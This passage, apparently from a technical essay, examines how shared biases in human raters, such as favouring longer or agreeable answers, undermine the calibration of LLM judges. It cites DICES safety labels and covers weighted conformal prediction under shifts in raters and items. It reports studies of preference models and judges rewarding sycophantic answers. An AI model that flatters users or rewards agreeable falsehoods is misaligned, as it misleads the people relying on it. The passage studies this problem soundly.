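Comparing groups can't reveal a bias that everyone has, and agreement rates can't either, because they compare labels only with other labels (see the section on correcting label errors). Calibration even favours a judge with the same bias. Suppose raters ignore quality and choose the longer of two responses 90% of the time. A judge that always picks the longer response agrees with them 90% of the time, so it would usually pass a test for 85% agreement. If the longer response is better in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the better one agrees with the raters only 50% of the time and fails.

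Modelling individual raters doesn't solve the problem. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch models, which estimate how strict each rater is. The models can identify a rater who is stricter than the others, but if all the raters are equally strict, the models can't distinguish this from worse content. High agreement within one pool of raters also doesn't carry over to another. In *M-GATE* (2026), three LLM judges' scores had an average correlation of about 0.83 with one another but only 0.65 with human raters' scores.

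The strongest evidence that raters share preferences concerns agreeable answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), five crowdworkers compared each truthful answer with one that went along with a user's misconception. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. A model trained to predict human preferences showed the same weakness, and it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

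In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue talking to the agreeable one. These people were more likely than the other participants to say that the agreeable system understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice is therefore an accurate label for which system people enjoy talking to, but a biased label for the quality of advice.

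*From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so preference datasets don't uniformly reward flattery.

Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that an assertive style biases human raters, who also give too little weight to factual errors. On length, *Language Model Council* (2024) has evidence from LLM judges rather than people. When the judges explained their choices between responses to emotional dilemmas, "more comprehensive" and "more detailed" were the second and third most common reasons, while "less verbose" came ninth.

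Detecting a shared bias requires information from outside the rater pool. The DICES conversations also have labels from Google's trust and safety experts. One expert labelled each conversation and a group of five checked the result. The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations, so a judge that always matched the majority would contradict the experts just as often. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%.

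Random slips can't explain such a one-sided difference, especially with about 100 raters per conversation. The rule that a single "Yes" made a conversation unsafe should also have made the crowd look strict. But the experts write the safety guidelines, so they may have applied a policy that the crowd didn't know or share. The comparison shows that the two pools have different standards, but not that the experts' standard is right.

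A developer without access to experts can test for a suspected bias by changing only one feature of the responses. For example, the developer could pad the worse response in each pair with text that adds no information, then count how often raters and the judge switch to preferring it. If both switch, calibrating on those raters' labels won't filter out the judge's mistakes.

### New raters, new instructions, new models

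Exchangeability can fail because the items change or because the same items would now get different labels. Reweighting can correct for some changes in the items, but it needs extra assumptions to correct for changes in the labels.

| What changes | What it affects | What can restore the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of questions | How common each kind of item is | Reweighting by kind of item |
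| Models under evaluation | The items, possibly in new ways | Reweighting if the calibration set has similar outputs, otherwise new labels |
| Proportions of known rater groups | The labels | Reweighting by group, if each group rates as before |
| Source of raters | The labels | New labels |
| Instructions | The labels | New labels |

Suppose coding questions made up 20% of the calibration items but make up 60% of current ones. Weighted conformal prediction then counts each coding item three times and every other item half a time. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, extend this to proportions that the developer has only estimated. Their prediction set includes every label that would be included under any plausible weights, and its coverage is at least

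$$1-\alpha-\delta_w-\tau_A-\kappa.$$

$\delta_w$ is the probability that the estimated ranges for the proportions are wrong, and $\tau_A$ measures changes in the items within each group. The last term, $\kappa$, is the average distance between the old and new label distributions for the same item. With two labels, it is the average difference between the shares of old and new raters who choose A. If a new pool's shares differ from the old pool's by 15 percentage points on average, a 90% guarantee falls to 75%. Shihab and Afrin don't discuss rater pools, but $\kappa$ covers the change in labels that comes from using a new pool.

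They also prove that this loss is unavoidable without further assumptions or new labels. When there are two possible labels, a method that guarantees 90% coverage however the labels change must return at least 1.8 labels on average, which provides almost no information.

In 336 tests that moved a judge from one task to another, coverage without reweighting averaged 88% and fell below 90% in 128 cases. With reweighting, coverage averaged 96% and fell below 90% in 48 cases, but the method returned an average of 1.87 of the two possible labels. A simpler method tuned on 60 labels from the new task fell below 90% in only 11 cases, but returned slightly more labels on average. Most of the protection thus came from returning both labels. The reference labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so the reweighting method remains untested on human preferences.

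New models can be a problem even if the raters stay the same. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two LLM judges graded answers to riddles from many language communities and were too lenient with the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. If the calibration set contains only weaker models' answers, it may have no such convincing wrong answers to reweight.

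Survey researchers reweight people in a similar way, and Petrova and colleagues adjust their rankings to census data. If the judge from the opening example were compared with a pool containing equal numbers of raters from A and B, its expected agreement would be $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.58 = 78\%$. This assumes that members of each group rate as they did in the old pool. Since demographics explain so little, matching age and ethnicity may leave most of the difference between, say, crowdworkers and doctors uncorrected.

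Collecting new labels is more reliable, and checking an existing threshold takes fewer labels than finding one. If new raters label 100 randomly chosen accepted items and disagree with at most 5, the old threshold passes the binomial test for a 10% disagreement risk at $\delta = 0.1$. The same check works after a change of instructions. If the threshold fails, the developer has to collect more labels and search for a new one.

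### Name the pool or look beyond it?

One response to these problems is for the certificate to state who the raters were, how the developer recruited them and what instructions they had, and to guarantee agreement only with such people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 LLM judges, warns that its human labels may reflect the cultural and linguistic perspectives of its North American annotators. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a machine-readable field for annotator demographics.

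The case for this view is that the mathematics proves nothing more, and that on matters of taste a judge may have nothing to match except people's opinions. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately describe differences between raters as diversity rather than bias. But an accurate description of the pool doesn't make its labels suitable for every purpose. If the raters reward agreeable falsehoods, a developer can honestly certify that a judge agrees with them when it rewards those falsehoods too.

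The other view is that a guarantee should be based on expert judgments or checkable facts. Ordinary raters may have little to say on some questions. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, participants chose "tie" in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. When a claim can be checked, an answer can be wrong even if most raters agree on it.

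However, experts are also a pool of raters with their own policies and disagreements, and many qualities of a response have no external test. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants found a human's and an AI's annotations similarly accurate, but 43.9% preferred the AI's and 23.4% preferred the human's, apparently because of style and structure. An expert check of accuracy would not have measured those qualities.

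Much of the conflict comes from asking "Which response is better?" when the answer mixes correctness with appeal. A developer can separate the two by certifying one judge against verified answers and another against the preferences of a named pool, using only responses that passed the first check. Naming the pool takes little effort and makes just as much sense when the raters are experts. The two views conflict when the pool and the standard give opposite verdicts on the same question, as they did on about 119 of the DICES conversations. The developer has to decide which takes precedence in such cases before collecting the calibration labels.
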